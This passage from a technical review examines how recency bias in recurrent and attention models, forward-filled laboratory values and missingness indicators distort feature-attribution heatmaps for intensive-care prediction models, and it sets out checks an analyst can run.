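Deleting recent measurements tests more directly how much they matter. Pike (2026) did this in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* for models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike trained them on 7,762 patients from one hospital and tested them on 43,878 from 204 others. A snapshot model used mainly the latest values, a trajectory model added summaries of severity, trend and variability, and an observation-pattern model also used the timing and frequency of measurements.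 Adding the trajectory summaries reduced the log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes, from 0.309 to 0.294, so older values carried information that the latest ones lacked.

Pike then compared removing the final 12 hours of values with removing the same number of measurements at random. Removing the final 12 hours was worse, by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.032 for the observation-pattern model. But when Pike kept only about a quarter of the measurements, keeping the most recent ones was no better for the trajectory model than choosing at random. Keeping measurements spread across the 48 hours was better than choosing at random, by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.043 for the observation-pattern model.

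Pike didn't retrain the models for these tests, so some of this harm probably comes from testing them on records unlike their training data. Further experiments support this. In models trained and tested within the multi-hospital data, observation patterns reduced the log loss by 0.004 on complete records. The benefit disappeared when Pike thinned the records to half of their measurements, and the patterns increased the log loss by 0.005 when only a quarter remained. Retraining on equally thinned records restored a benefit of about 0.004 at both levels, but it made the observation-pattern model worse on complete records, by 0.004 after training on half of the measurements and 0.018 after training on a quarter. When the final 12 hours were missing, the patterns made predictions worse even after recalibration.

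Pike computed no attributions, and simulated deletions may not resemble real changes in monitoring. The results still make it plausible that an accurate heatmap would show more importance in the last 12 hours, but they don't justify a heatmap that shows none earlier.

### Models whose design favours recent input

Some models are built to favor recent data. *Chain-of-Influence* (2025) describes an earlier model, ATTAIN, whose attention weights include a decay factor that can give more weight to events near the prediction time. *Structure-Aware Set Transformers* (2026) subtracts $|\Delta t|/\tau$ from the attention score between two observations, where $\Delta t$ is the time between them and $\tau$ is a learned constant. This multiplies each weight by $e^{-|\Delta t|/\tau}$ before the weights are scaled to sum to one. If $\tau$ is 6 hours, the factor for an observation 12 hours away is about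 0.14.

If a model with this kind of decay calculates a result's age from the time of its grid cell instead of the time of measurement, it treats a day-old result forward-filled into the latest hour as new and does not reduce its weight.

Recurrent networks have a less explicit preference. The most common type in this field, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), updates a memory $c_t$ at every step:

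$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde{c}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory remains. Along the direct path through the memory, the effect of step $t$ on the final step $T$ shrinks by one forget gate per step:

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t}\approx\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s.$$

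With a forget gate of 0.9, 8% of the effect remains after 24 hourly steps, compared with 79% for a gate of 0.99. On a 5-minute grid, the same day takes 288 steps, and only 5.5% remains even with a gate of 0.99. The approximation omits the indirect effects that arise because the gates also depend on the network's previous output. These effects pass through weight matrices at every step and also fade if the weights are small enough.

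### Vanishing saliency and input-cell attention

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) showed in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* how this shrinkage affects explanations based on saliency, the size of the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Their derivation overstates the shrinkage because it also multiplies by the output gate at every step, although the memory passes from one step to the next without going through that gate. Their experiments don't depend on this detail.

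Researchers created artificial data with 100 variables over 100 steps, all random noise except for a block of cells that identified the class. They put the block early, in the middle or late in the series, and measured how well the saliency map overlapped with the input.

| Position of the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
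|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Late | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

When the signal came early, the LSTM did barely better than guessing. It had not learned to use the signal, so the attribution method was not at fault for the blank map. When the signal came in the middle, the model was right 98.6% of the time and must have used those cells, but the overlap was still zero. The low overlaps elsewhere are partly due to the measure, which compares the map with the whole input, including noise.

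A near-zero gradient doesn't mean that an early value had no influence, and integrated gradients can recover some of what it misses.

Input-cell attention changes the network instead of the attribution method. At each step, the LSTM receives a learned weighted mixture of all inputs so far, which gives every earlier input a shorter route to the output. Ismail and colleagues also tried it on brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. The rest period contained no information about which task they had performed, but it contained more than 70% of the cells that saliency ranked in the top tenth for the standard LSTM. Removing that top tenth lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 2 points. Removing the cells highlighted by the input-cell version lowered the standard LSTM's accuracy by 6 points, so the standard LSTM had been relying on input that its own saliency map did not highlight.

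The remedy requires training a different model, which doesn't always predict as well. When the signal's position varied between examples, the input-cell version was right 77.6% of the time, while an LSTM with ordinary self-attention was right 100% of the time.

In a follow-up, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten attribution methods on recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, using 70 artificial datasets, and found problems besides recency. For the LSTM, removing the highest-scoring input cells hurt performance about as much as removing cells in random order. Across models, the methods often found the right time step but highlighted nearly every variable in it. A clinical heatmap could therefore highlight a forward-filled potassium value just because blood pressure fell suddenly at the same time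 step.

Temporal saliency rescaling scores each time step first and then the variables within the important steps. For a convolutional network tested on time series with a signal in the middle, it raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399, but required much more computation.

More recent evidence is more favorable to gradient methods. On hospital records, Fan and colleagues found integrated gradients among the most faithful methods. DeepLIFT, a faster related method, and LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, each did worse than random highlighting in three of nine comparisons. A method that weights attention by its gradients beat integrated gradients in four of the six comparisons where the model had attention layers, and ran about 15 times faster. These tests measured how removing highlighted inputs changed the prediction, and didn't separately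 check whether early hours received as much importance as they should.

### Fourteen methods on one circulatory-failure model

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, by Yadav and Subbian, gives the clearest clinical example of empty early hours. It applies 14 attribution methods to a small transformer on the circulatory-failure task from the Bern benchmark. The data have 231 features at 5-minute steps over 7 days, so one patient's record has 2,016 steps and 465,696 cells. The transformer was restricted so that each prediction should depend only on current and earlier steps.

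The attribution maps came from two patients, each with more than one period of circulatory failure. For most methods, the maps for two neighbouring steps during a period of failure were compared. Gradient methods and SHAP methods (which approximate Shapley values) gave the current step the highest scores and left earlier steps almost empty. The maps also changed sharply within 5 minutes, although the patient's condition had presumably changed little. Some of that change is unavoidable, because a map that highlights only the current step must highlight a different column 5 minutes later.

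The maps may be roughly right to show an empty history, because Yèche and colleagues found no benefit from history on this task. Yadav and Subbian instead treat the empty history as a failure of the methods. But the new model scored 68.1 for the area under the precision-recall curve, against 34.8 for a standard transformer, so it may use history that the benchmark's models couldn't exploit.

A leak from later data is another possible explanation. Yadav and Subbian report that occlusion, ablation and permutation also assigned importance to time steps after the prediction, and they consider this a flaw in the methods. If a model can't use later steps, altering them can't affect its prediction, so their scores should be exactly zero. Nonzero scores point to a leak in the model or an error in the calculation.

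The paper does not include a study of imputation. Because the benchmark fills forward, much of what looks like attention to the present could be attention to old laboratory results carried into the current row. In this unit, monitors record most vital signs every 2 minutes, so the current cell for a vital sign usually holds a new measurement. If the laboratory measures lactate every 2 hours, only one lactate cell in 24 holds a new measurement.

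#### The case for learned masks

Yadav and Subbian prefer the two learned-mask methods they tested, Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar) and ExtremalMask (Enguehard). These methods produced maps that changed smoothly, with scores that rose before or close to the onset of failure. Users can also add constraints, such as requiring the prediction to keep its label. Yadav and Subbian recommend the maps for developing and debugging models and leave bedside use to future work.

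This evidence is qualitative. Dynamask's objective rewards smoothness, so a smooth map doesn't show that the method found what the model used. Forward filling also causes a problem when Dynamask masks a cell by replacing it with a local average. Deep inside a filled run, that average equals the cell's value, so masking changes nothing and the optimiser is unlikely to mark the cell as important. ExtremalMask doesn't use a fixed average, but *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) lists it among the methods designed for dense, regularly sampled series.

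*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) compared integrated gradients with both masks, ExtremalMask and Dynamask, on a recurrent network that predicts death from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The test removed the 50 highest-scoring cells one at a time and added up how far the prediction moved at each removal. Integrated gradients scored 0.342, ExtremalMask 0.204 and Dynamask 0.052, where higher is better. ExtremalMask did far better on an older test, which removes the top fifth of cells at once and measures how far the predicted probability falls. It scored 0.234, against 0.001 for integrated gradients.

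Jang and colleagues attribute the reversal to effects that cancel out when cells that raise the predicted risk are removed together with cells that lower it. The masks avoided this cancellation because they tended to give zero importance to cells that pushed against the prediction, but this also hid those cells from the reader. Jang and colleagues proposed the new measure alongside a competing method of their own, based on integrated gradients. They also filled missing entries with a constant, so the ranking could differ on a forward-filled grid.

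### Recurrent models can also react too slowly

A model that forgets old input quickly can still respond slowly to new input. *Improving Recurrent Neural Network Responsiveness to Acute Clinical Events* (Ledbetter, Laksana and colleagues, 2020) studied this predictive lag in LSTMs that estimate the chance of survival in a children's intensive care unit. One child's Glasgow Coma Scale score fell from 7 to 4, a serious loss of consciousness. The standard model's estimate of survival dropped only from 0.76 to 0.70 when the new score arrived.

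To address this, they gave the network each input several times in a row and kept only the last prediction. With five repeats, the estimate for the same child fell from 0.69 to 0.50. For this child and one other, the standard model lagged the new one by about 1 to 2 hours. Across the test patients, the new model's immediate response to sudden changes was two to three times larger. Its area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) one hour after admission was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the standard model, but the two differed little after 12 hours. Adding an attention layer instead brought no improvement.

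Repeating each row may shorten the model's memory. With five repeats, information from 24 rows back passes through 120 updates instead of 24. At a constant forget gate of 0.9, the share that survives falls from 8% to 0.0003%. Training can adjust the gates, which could reduce this loss. Ledbetter and colleagues raised the risk but did not fully test it.

*Predicting High Flow Nasal Cannula Failure in an Intensive Care Unit* (Pappy, Aczon and colleagues, 2022) used three repeats to predict which children would need stronger breathing support. This improved on a standard LSTM, but the gain was slight once the network also reused a layer trained on more than 9,000 other stays.

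The same study carries laboratory results forward, which is a form of input repetition, so even a standard LSTM receives each result many times. Part of the delayed response may come through these copies. If so, high scores for the copies would accurately reflect how the model works, even though only one measurement was taken.

### When the latest cell is a copy

The latest cell for a laboratory test rarely holds a fresh measurement, which worsens the harm that recency does to a heatmap. At a randomly chosen hour in the PhysioNet sepsis data, that cell holds a real measurement less than 10% of the time for nearly every laboratory variable. Otherwise, it would hold a copy of an earlier value or a default.

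The two effects multiply. Suppose the last result is $A$ hours old, and a model that adds up weighted values gives each hour $r$ times the weight of the hour after it. The measured cell then holds this share of its filled run's importance:

$$\frac{r^{A}(1-r)}{1-r^{A+1}},$$

or $1/(A+1)$ if all hours count equally.

| Age of the last result | Equal weights | Weight falls 10% per hour back | Weight halves per hour back |
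|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 47% | 33% |
| 5 hours | 17% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 11 hours | 8.3% | 4.4% | 0.02% |

When a result is recent, even a strong preference for recent hours leaves a third of the importance on the real measurement. Once the result is 11 hours old, the same preference leaves almost none there. Vital signs are affected much less. The last column of a heatmap can therefore show a heart rate from a few minutes ago beside a lactate from the previous day, with no indication that one is older.

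## Checking whether an explanation is affected

An analyst can test whether these effects distort a particular heatmap. The checks below are ordered by effort. The first ones use only the attribution scores and the observation mask, later ones also need the imputation code, and the last ones require training new models.

### Compare importance with the number of filled cells

The analyst adds up the absolute scores in the filled cells and divides by the total:

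$$S_{\text{filled}}=\frac{\sum_{t,i}(1-m_{t,i})\,|a_{t,i}|}{\sum_{t,i}|a_{t,i}|}.$$

One check compares the share of total absolute attribution that falls on filled cells with the share of cells in the grid that are filled. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores from cancelling. If the share of attribution is larger, filled cells receive more importance, on average, than measured ones. Equal shares don't rule out a problem, because they mean that copied and measured values receive the same importance on average. If 90% of a laboratory variable's cells are copies, about 90% of its importance then falls in hours without a test.

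Suppose the model in the lactate example also used heart rate and pH, with the same hourly weights. A nurse charted the heart rate every hour, and it was always 2 standard deviations above the mean. Nobody measured pH, so all six pH cells hold the mean.

| Variable | Filled cells | Share of cells | Importance in filled cells | Total importance | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0 | 3.94 | 0% |
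| Lactate | 4 of 6 | 66.7% | 3.88 | 5.44 | 71.3% |
| pH | 6 of 6 | 100% | 0 | 0 | – |
| All three | 10 of 18 | 55.6% | 3.88 | 9.38 | 41.3% |

Across the whole grid, filled cells account for less of the importance than their share of the cells, but for lactate they account for more. The overall figure is low because heart rate has no filled cells and because the pH cells, which equal the baseline, score zero. The analyst should therefore calculate the shares for each variable separately, and count copies of a measurement separately from default values.

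*GARLIC* (2026), which describes a graph-based attention model for intensive care, gives another reason to make comparisons within one variable. In its case study, signals with fewer observations tended to receive disproportionately high importance per observation. These signals also have the most gaps, so in a comparison across variables, an effect of infrequent measurement can look like an effect of filling.

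If nobody saved the mask, the analyst has to rebuild it from the raw records, because guessing it from repeated values would overstate the filled share. The check is pointless for methods that skip unmeasured cells. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, for example, multiplies each cell's representation by the mask, so gaps contribute nothing to the patterns it extracts.

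A high share doesn't prove that the scores misdescribe the model, which did use those cells.

### Plot importance against the age of the value

The age of a cell is the number of hours since the measurement it repeats. A measured cell has age 0, its first copy has age 1, and cells before the first measurement have no age. For each variable, the analyst averages the absolute attribution scores at each age over many patients and plots the averages against age. If a ten-hour-old copy scores as high as a new measurement, readers cannot tell from the explanation that the value is old. This matters most for variables such as lactate, which can change within hours.

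A plot of attribution score against the age of the value can mislead if it pools all hours of the grid. In the lactate example, the six cells have ages 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, and the average scores at ages 0 to 3 are 0.78, 1.56, 0.25 and 0.50. One-hour-old copies score twice as high as measurements on average only because one of them is in the last hour, where the model's weight is largest. It is better to compare cells in the same hour across patients. At hour 6, this model gives a lactate of 3 a score of 3 whether the blood sample is new or five hours old, so the line is flat.

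Staff repeat tests on patients who worry them, so older results tend to be closer to normal and may get lower attribution scores for that reason alone. Dividing each score by the value's distance from the baseline removes much of this effect. With integrated gradients, the quotient is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input, which measures how strongly the model responds to that cell.

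Comparing cells within the same hour also guards against attribution methods that favour the latest hour regardless of what the model does, as the gradient and SHAP maps in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* may have done. However, this comparison doesn't test the earlier hours. To test those, the analyst can change an old result, refill the grid and run the model again. If the prediction changes but every cell holding that result scores near zero, the attribution method has probably missed the result's influence.

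### Delete measurements and refill

One check is to delete a real measurement from the raw record, rerun the filling code and compute a new heatmap with the same model. If the cells that held the measurement and its forward-filled copies keep most of their importance, the heatmap depends little on whether anyone took a measurement there.

In the lactate example, deleting the hour 5 result and forward filling again gives a row of six 2s. The cells at hours 5 and 6 contributed 4.5 points to the original score and contribute 3 to the new one, so they keep two-thirds of their importance. They account for 76% of the new score, although the only remaining measurement is from hour 1.

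How much importance remains after the deletion depends on how similar successive results are. If the hour 1 result had also been 3, deleting the hour 5 result would not have changed the filled row or any score. For a model that receives only the filled grid, this can be known without running the check. The check is more informative for models that also receive the mask or the time since the last measurement, because those inputs change when a measurement is deleted.

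A single deletion may be unrepresentative, so the analyst should repeat the check on many measurements. Pike followed the same procedure in a thinning experiment and repeated each random deletion ten times. A heatmap may still look strange after a deletion only because the thinned record is unlike the training data. Faithfulness tests that remove highlighted inputs have the same problem.

### Plant a decisive measurement in synthetic data

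Synthetic data is useful for checking attributions because the analyst decides which measurements should receive importance, which nobody knows for a real record. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses a common method, adding a pattern to random noise in a short window so that only this window separates the classes. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides a Python package that generates such series, records where the window is and scores attribution methods against it. One of the scores, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the window.

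To test the effect of filling, the analyst must also delete values, fill the gaps and train the model on the result. The analyst can then calculate the share of importance twice, once for the decisive measurement's own cell and once for its whole filled run. In the lactate example, if the hour 5 result is the decisive one, its cell holds 27.6% of the importance and its run holds 82.8%. The 55.2-point difference is importance assigned to a copy of the right measurement, and the remaining 17.2% was assigned to the wrong measurement.

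The gaps need to resemble those in hospital records. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that forecast the course of individual patients, added treatment responses of known size to the heart rate or creatinine values in 400 real intensive-care records. It then trained regressions to recover each patient's response. With a new value every hour, the regressions explained 57% to 63% of the variation between patients when the responses could reach one standard deviation. With new values only at the real measurement times, the same kind of regression explained at most 22%.

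A version that used only the hours when the recorded value changed reached 44% for heart rate. No version passed the study's threshold of 20% for creatinine, which repeated its previous value in 97% of hours.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish synthetic from real records. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.963 to 0.641 once new values appeared in the synthetic records only when the real value had changed, and the gaps in the synthetic treatment data matched the real ones. A low area under the curve is only weak evidence of realism, because in related data the same test did not detect a heart rate that was 15 beats per minute too high throughout.

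This work measured recovery of treatment responses, not attributions, but it implies that an explanation can miss a planted creatinine result because the filled record no longer contains enough information. The analyst should therefore first confirm that the model predicts the synthetic outcome well. Even then, a good score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the hospital's own model, which may rely on different patterns.

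### Refit with another imputer

The most demanding check is to impute the missing values with a different method, retrain the model and compare the explanations. Explanations also change for other reasons, so the comparison needs a control.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, repeatedly computed SHAP values for four datasets with one row per person. In one case, two explanations of the same model's decision to refuse the same applicant a loan had none of their top three reasons in common. The runs differed mainly in the random sample of 100 people whose values stood in for absent inputs. Retraining the model with another random seed also changed the rankings, generally more than resampling did on the smaller datasets and less on the larger ones.

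The Jaccard index compares the tops of two rankings by dividing the number of variables on both lists by the number on at least one. If one top three is lactate, blood pressure and heart rate, and the other has pH instead of heart rate, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Hwang and colleagues found that such measures exposed disagreements that the plain distance between two sets of scores could understate.

The analyst should retrain the model several times with the same imputer and different seeds before trying another imputer. The choice of imputer affects the explanation if feature rankings differ clearly more between imputers than between seeds. A full estimate of the uncertainty takes a lot of computing. With 40% of values missing, Golchian and Wright imputed each dataset 40 times, and refitting a model 15 times on each version gives 600 models per dataset.

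It is also better to compare attributions for whole variables or measured cells than for every cell of the grid. A mean-filled cell often scores zero by construction, while a forward-filled cell usually doesn't, so cell-by-cell maps for the two methods will differ even if both models use the measurements in the same way.

When two imputation methods lead to different explanations, the difference doesn't show which is right, and both can be wrong even when they agree. In the lactate example, forward filling puts 71.3% of the importance in filled cells and linear interpolation puts 72.6% there, so the two maps look alike and are misleading in the same way. Vo and colleagues report that earlier work by Payrovnaziri and colleagues found more stable importance rankings with MICE than with mean or nearest-neighbour filling, but that stability doesn't show the rankings were correct.

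### How filling changes what a model learns

Two studies from autumn 2026 show that the fill affects more than the heatmap. Both measure predictions, not attributions.

Siddappa and colleagues filled the missing values in the PhysioNet sepsis data in nine ways and trained an XGBoost model with the same settings on each version. They withheld the mask and the time since the last measurement, so the datasets differed only in their filled values. Forward filling gave the best hourly predictions, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.787, against 0.733 for mean filling. With one score per patient, the gap was smaller (0.816 against 0.804) and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

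For each method, they then listed the 1,211 patients with the highest predicted risk, a tenth of the 12,101 in the test set. The forward-filling list had a Jaccard index of only 0.40 to 0.45 with the other lists, which means that about four in ten of its patients were missing from any given one of them. Most of the patients who appeared on one list but not the other never developed sepsis.

All the models used the same random seed, so the study did not directly measure how much retraining alone changes the lists. The closest comparison is between two neural-network imputers that differ only in their random noise, and their lists overlapped by 0.75. Chance differences in training are therefore unlikely to explain an overlap as low as 0.40.

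Siddappa and colleagues suggest that the last result before a gap tends to be abnormal, because staff test patients who worry them, and that forward filling preserves this signal. They also suggest that an old extreme value may keep the predicted risk high whether or not the patient is getting worse, but they did not test either explanation.

The timing of the alerts somewhat supports the second. In a comparison with one neural imputer, 111 patients with sepsis appeared only on the forward-filling list. For 63 of them, the alert came before the first hour labelled as sepsis, with a median lead of 5 hours. Patients on both lists had leads of 22 to 26 hours. But patients who appeared only on the other imputer's list had a median lead of 2.5 hours, so late alerts are not limited to forward filling.

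Completeness implies that if two models differ in how far they place a patient's risk above the baseline, at least some of their attribution scores must also differ. The alert lists can't show whether the differing scores belong to filled or measured cells.

Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, tested how easily a model could recognise a patient in the same sepsis data. A classifier received two hourly records, 6 to 24 hours apart, and predicted whether they came from the same person. Hendel also trained models to predict sepsis within 12 hours and tested them first on patients whose other hours were in the training data, then on patients new to the model. All figures are areas under the ROC curve.

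| Filling | Recognising a patient | Sepsis, patients shared with training | Sepsis, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Mean | 0.914 | 0.725 | 0.693 |
| Forward, for up to 6 hours | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.706 |
| Regression on current and earlier values | 0.978 | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Forward, without limit | 0.993 | 0.887 | 0.740 |

Forward filling without a limit made patients almost perfectly recognisable because it repeats the same values from hour to hour. It seemed to improve sepsis prediction by 0.163 over unfilled data when the training and test sets shared patients, but by only 0.046 for new patients. This exaggerated improvement also appeared in a second dataset with death as the outcome, although the two datasets share a hospital. In the sepsis data, the exaggeration disappeared when training used only a test patient's earlier hours, with outcomes already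 known at the time of prediction.

A copied creatinine value could therefore get a high attribution because it helps the model identify a patient from the training data, rather than because of what it indicates about the kidneys. This is conjecture, since Hendel computed no attributions, but it is a good reason to run all five checks on patients outside the training data.

Part of a forward-filled value's attribution score may also reflect when staff took measurements rather than what they found, because a recurrent network can recognise gaps from repeated values. In new patients, the hour of the stay and the number of recent measurements predicted sepsis with an area under the curve of 0.761, and adding the unfilled clinical values raised this only to 0.779.

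### Rankings on complete and imputed records

*Mission imputable* (Saha Roy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from models trained on patients with no missing values with rankings from the same models retrained on a larger group after imputation. The data had one row per patient and no forward filling.

For diagnosing COVID-19 in patients at a São Paulo hospital, blood counts such as leukocytes and platelets were the most important variables both before and after imputation. Some lower-ranked tests for other infections mattered only after imputation. For predicting which patients would need intensive or semi-intensive care, the model trained on imputed data gave more weight to other viral infections.

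The ranking of predictors also shifted in COVID-19 patients from MIMIC-IV. With complete records, the model relied heavily on blood carbon dioxide and markers of inflammation. After imputation, the top predictors included blood pH and oxygen as well as carbon dioxide.

These shifts don't isolate the effect of imputation, because the patients changed too. The São Paulo data grew from 362 to 1,591 patients and the MIMIC-IV data from 317 to 3,337. In MIMIC-IV, 89% of the patients with complete records went to intensive care, compared with 32% of the larger group. Saha Roy and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on complete MIMIC-IV records to this selection, since staff run the full set of tests mainly on very sick patients.

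A cleaner test would compare explanations of predictions for the same patients before and after deleting and refilling some of their values. Saha Roy and colleagues had suitable data. They deleted between 5% and 90% of the values from the complete records to measure imputation error, but they reported no SHAP values for those versions.

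## Whether a filled value or a gap should count as evidence

If these checks show that filled cells receive much of the importance, the analyst still has to decide whether that is a fault. That depends on who will use the explanation and for what purpose.

A developer looking for faults in a model needs to know which inputs the model used. In the lactate example, the copy at hour 6 contributes 3 points to a score of 5.44, and changing that cell alone would change the score. An explanation that assigned the cell zero attribution would be wrong about the model and would hide a possible fault, which is that the model gives the copy twice the weight of the measurement. If an old abnormal result keeps a patient's predicted risk high, as Siddappa and colleagues suspect can happen with forward filling, the copies' attributions would show this hour by hour.

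A doctor at the bedside needs something to check or act on. The doctor can look up the hour 5 result, ask whether the sample was reliable and order another test, but can't do any of this with the value copied forward to hour 6. The copy also adds no information about the patient's blood beyond the hour 5 result.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who work on Shapley values have a similar disagreement about inputs that vary together. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two definitions of the prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are present:

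$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big],\qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

The interventional version, $v_{\text{int}}$, fixes the known inputs and varies the others as if they were unrelated to the known ones. The observational version, $v_{\text{obs}}$, uses the known inputs to estimate the others, so a high waist measurement, for example, makes a high body mass index (BMI) more likely.

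Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left BMI out of the model. Interventional Shapley values gave BMI no importance. Observational values gave it some, because BMI correlates with inputs the model used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses, because the observational one confuses association with causation. But Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

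Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change to get a different answer from the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. In their test on loan data, setting the top-ranked inputs to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ is exactly how much the output drops when input $i$ is set to its average.

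A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares less about any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data. The researchers simulated a response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

On a filled grid, an explanation that is true to the data, which the doctor might seem to need, returns only part of the credit to the measurement. Suppose a model outputs only the value in the hour 6 cell, which is a copy of the hour 5 result of 3, and the two cells are always equal. With an average of zero as the baseline, the interventional version gives all 3 points to the copy. The observational version, which is the one true to the data, gives 1.5 points to each cell because either one reveals the other. If the result had five copies instead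 of one, the measured cell would get only 0.5.

It is also unclear whether the explanation would describe the real data or the imputed data. Li and colleagues point out that standard imputation replaces the real distribution of the inputs with a substitute, and that this error passes into every Shapley value. In a forward-filled dataset, much of the correlation between neighbouring hours comes from the filling and not from the patients.

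### Explaining the whole pipeline

When inputs are independent, the interventional and observational versions agree, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model in terms of the independent factors behind its inputs. Explaining the pipeline $f(g(r))$, with measurements as the inputs, partly achieves this by removing the copies, which depend entirely on other inputs. In the example above, the hour 5 result is then the only input and gets all 3 points under either version.

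Both the developer and the doctor can accept this explanation. The hospital runs the whole pipeline, so the explanation is true to the system that made the prediction, and every score for a value belongs to a result in the chart. The dispute remains, because real measurements such as lactate and pH still vary together. The developer also still needs scores for individual cells to check whether $f$ favours recent hours.

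A default value is in the grid because nobody ordered the test, so there is no measurement to attribute its effect to. The effect should be attributed to the absence of a test, which can itself be evidence.

### When a missing test predicts the outcome

An analyst can give the model this evidence directly by adding the observation mask to its inputs. The mask's entries are then called missingness indicators. Statisticians have used them since at least 1975, but Lipton and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used them with recurrent networks. They trained models to recognise 128 diagnoses from the records of the children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the diagnoses.

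| Inputs | Logistic regression | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-filled values | 0.746 | 0.806 |
| Forward-filled values and indicators | 0.744 | 0.821 |
| Zero-filled values | 0.724 | 0.813 |
| Zero-filled values and indicators | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Indicators only | 0.692 | 0.783 |

The LSTM did nearly as well with the indicators alone as with forward-filled values alone. Without indicators, it did slightly better when gaps were filled with zeros than when they were forward-filled. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat values very close to zero as gaps. If so, an attribution score on a zero-filled cell reflects a missing test, even though a heatmap would label it with the variable's name.

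A more widely cited figure comes from adult intensive care. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) used an older version of the MIMIC database to record which of 36 laboratory results were present on each of a patient's first three days in intensive care. A logistic regression on these indicators alone reached an area under the curve of 0.684 for death within 30 days of discharge. Siddappa and colleagues report this result as 0.68 for 30-day mortality.

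That was one of their better results. Across all models, days and outcomes, indicators alone averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of SAPS-II, a standard severity score. Adding the indicators to SAPS-II raised its average to 0.73, so they contained information that the score lacked. Sharafoddini and colleagues also found that, on the third day, a method for selecting predictors chose more indicators than measured values. They suggest that nearly everyone gets the same tests on the first day, while later orders depend more on the patient's condition.

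*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of signal in general wards in South Korea. The study tested a commercial score that warns of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Lactate results were missing for over 80% of patients without such an event, but for only 7% of patients with one. In a model that used only vital signs and age, adding a yes-or-no input for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests raised the area under the curve from 0.831 to 0.849.

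The commercial score itself has no such input. It carries the last result forward and fills in a normal value if there is none. When Sim and colleagues replaced those normal values with random draws from the range of observed results, the area under the curve fell from 0.918 to 0.883. The draws came from separate ranges for patients with and without an event, which should have made prediction easier. Some of the drop probably occurred because the model had learned from records filled with normal values, but the drop still supports their explanation that the default value had indicated that nobody ordered the test.

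Indicators also make a model depend on how staff behave. Sharafoddini and colleagues describe this as learning from "practice patterns rather than physiologic patterns". Lipton and colleagues warn that a deployed model may change those practices and so invalidate its own predictions, though they doubt anyone can remove the signal completely. Pike's models that used observation patterns did worse when measurements became sparser.

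Hüser, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from *RMS*, a system for monitoring breathing failure in intensive care. One of its models predicts whether a patient will need a breathing tube again after staff remove it. The model relies almost entirely on variables that clinical policy influences, and it transferred poorly from Bern to Amsterdam. A hospital considering a model therefore needs to know how much its predictions depend on test results and how much on testing habits.

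### How credit divides among value, indicator and elapsed time

Models usually receive an indicator alongside each value to show whether it was measured or imputed. In *A Recurrent Neural Network Model for Predicting Activated Partial Thromboplastin Time* (Boie, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022), which models how patients respond to the blood thinner heparin, the indicator is one for a measured laboratory value and zero for an imputed one. Hüser and colleagues also record the minutes since the last measurement, or −1 if there has been none. The elapsed time distinguishes a value carried forward for one hour from the same value carried forward for ten, since the indicator is zero for both.

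Suppose a model uses the last lactate value $x$, the indicator $m$ and the elapsed time $\delta$ in hours, up to 10:

$$F=x\left(1-\frac{\delta}{10}\right)+0.5\,m.$$

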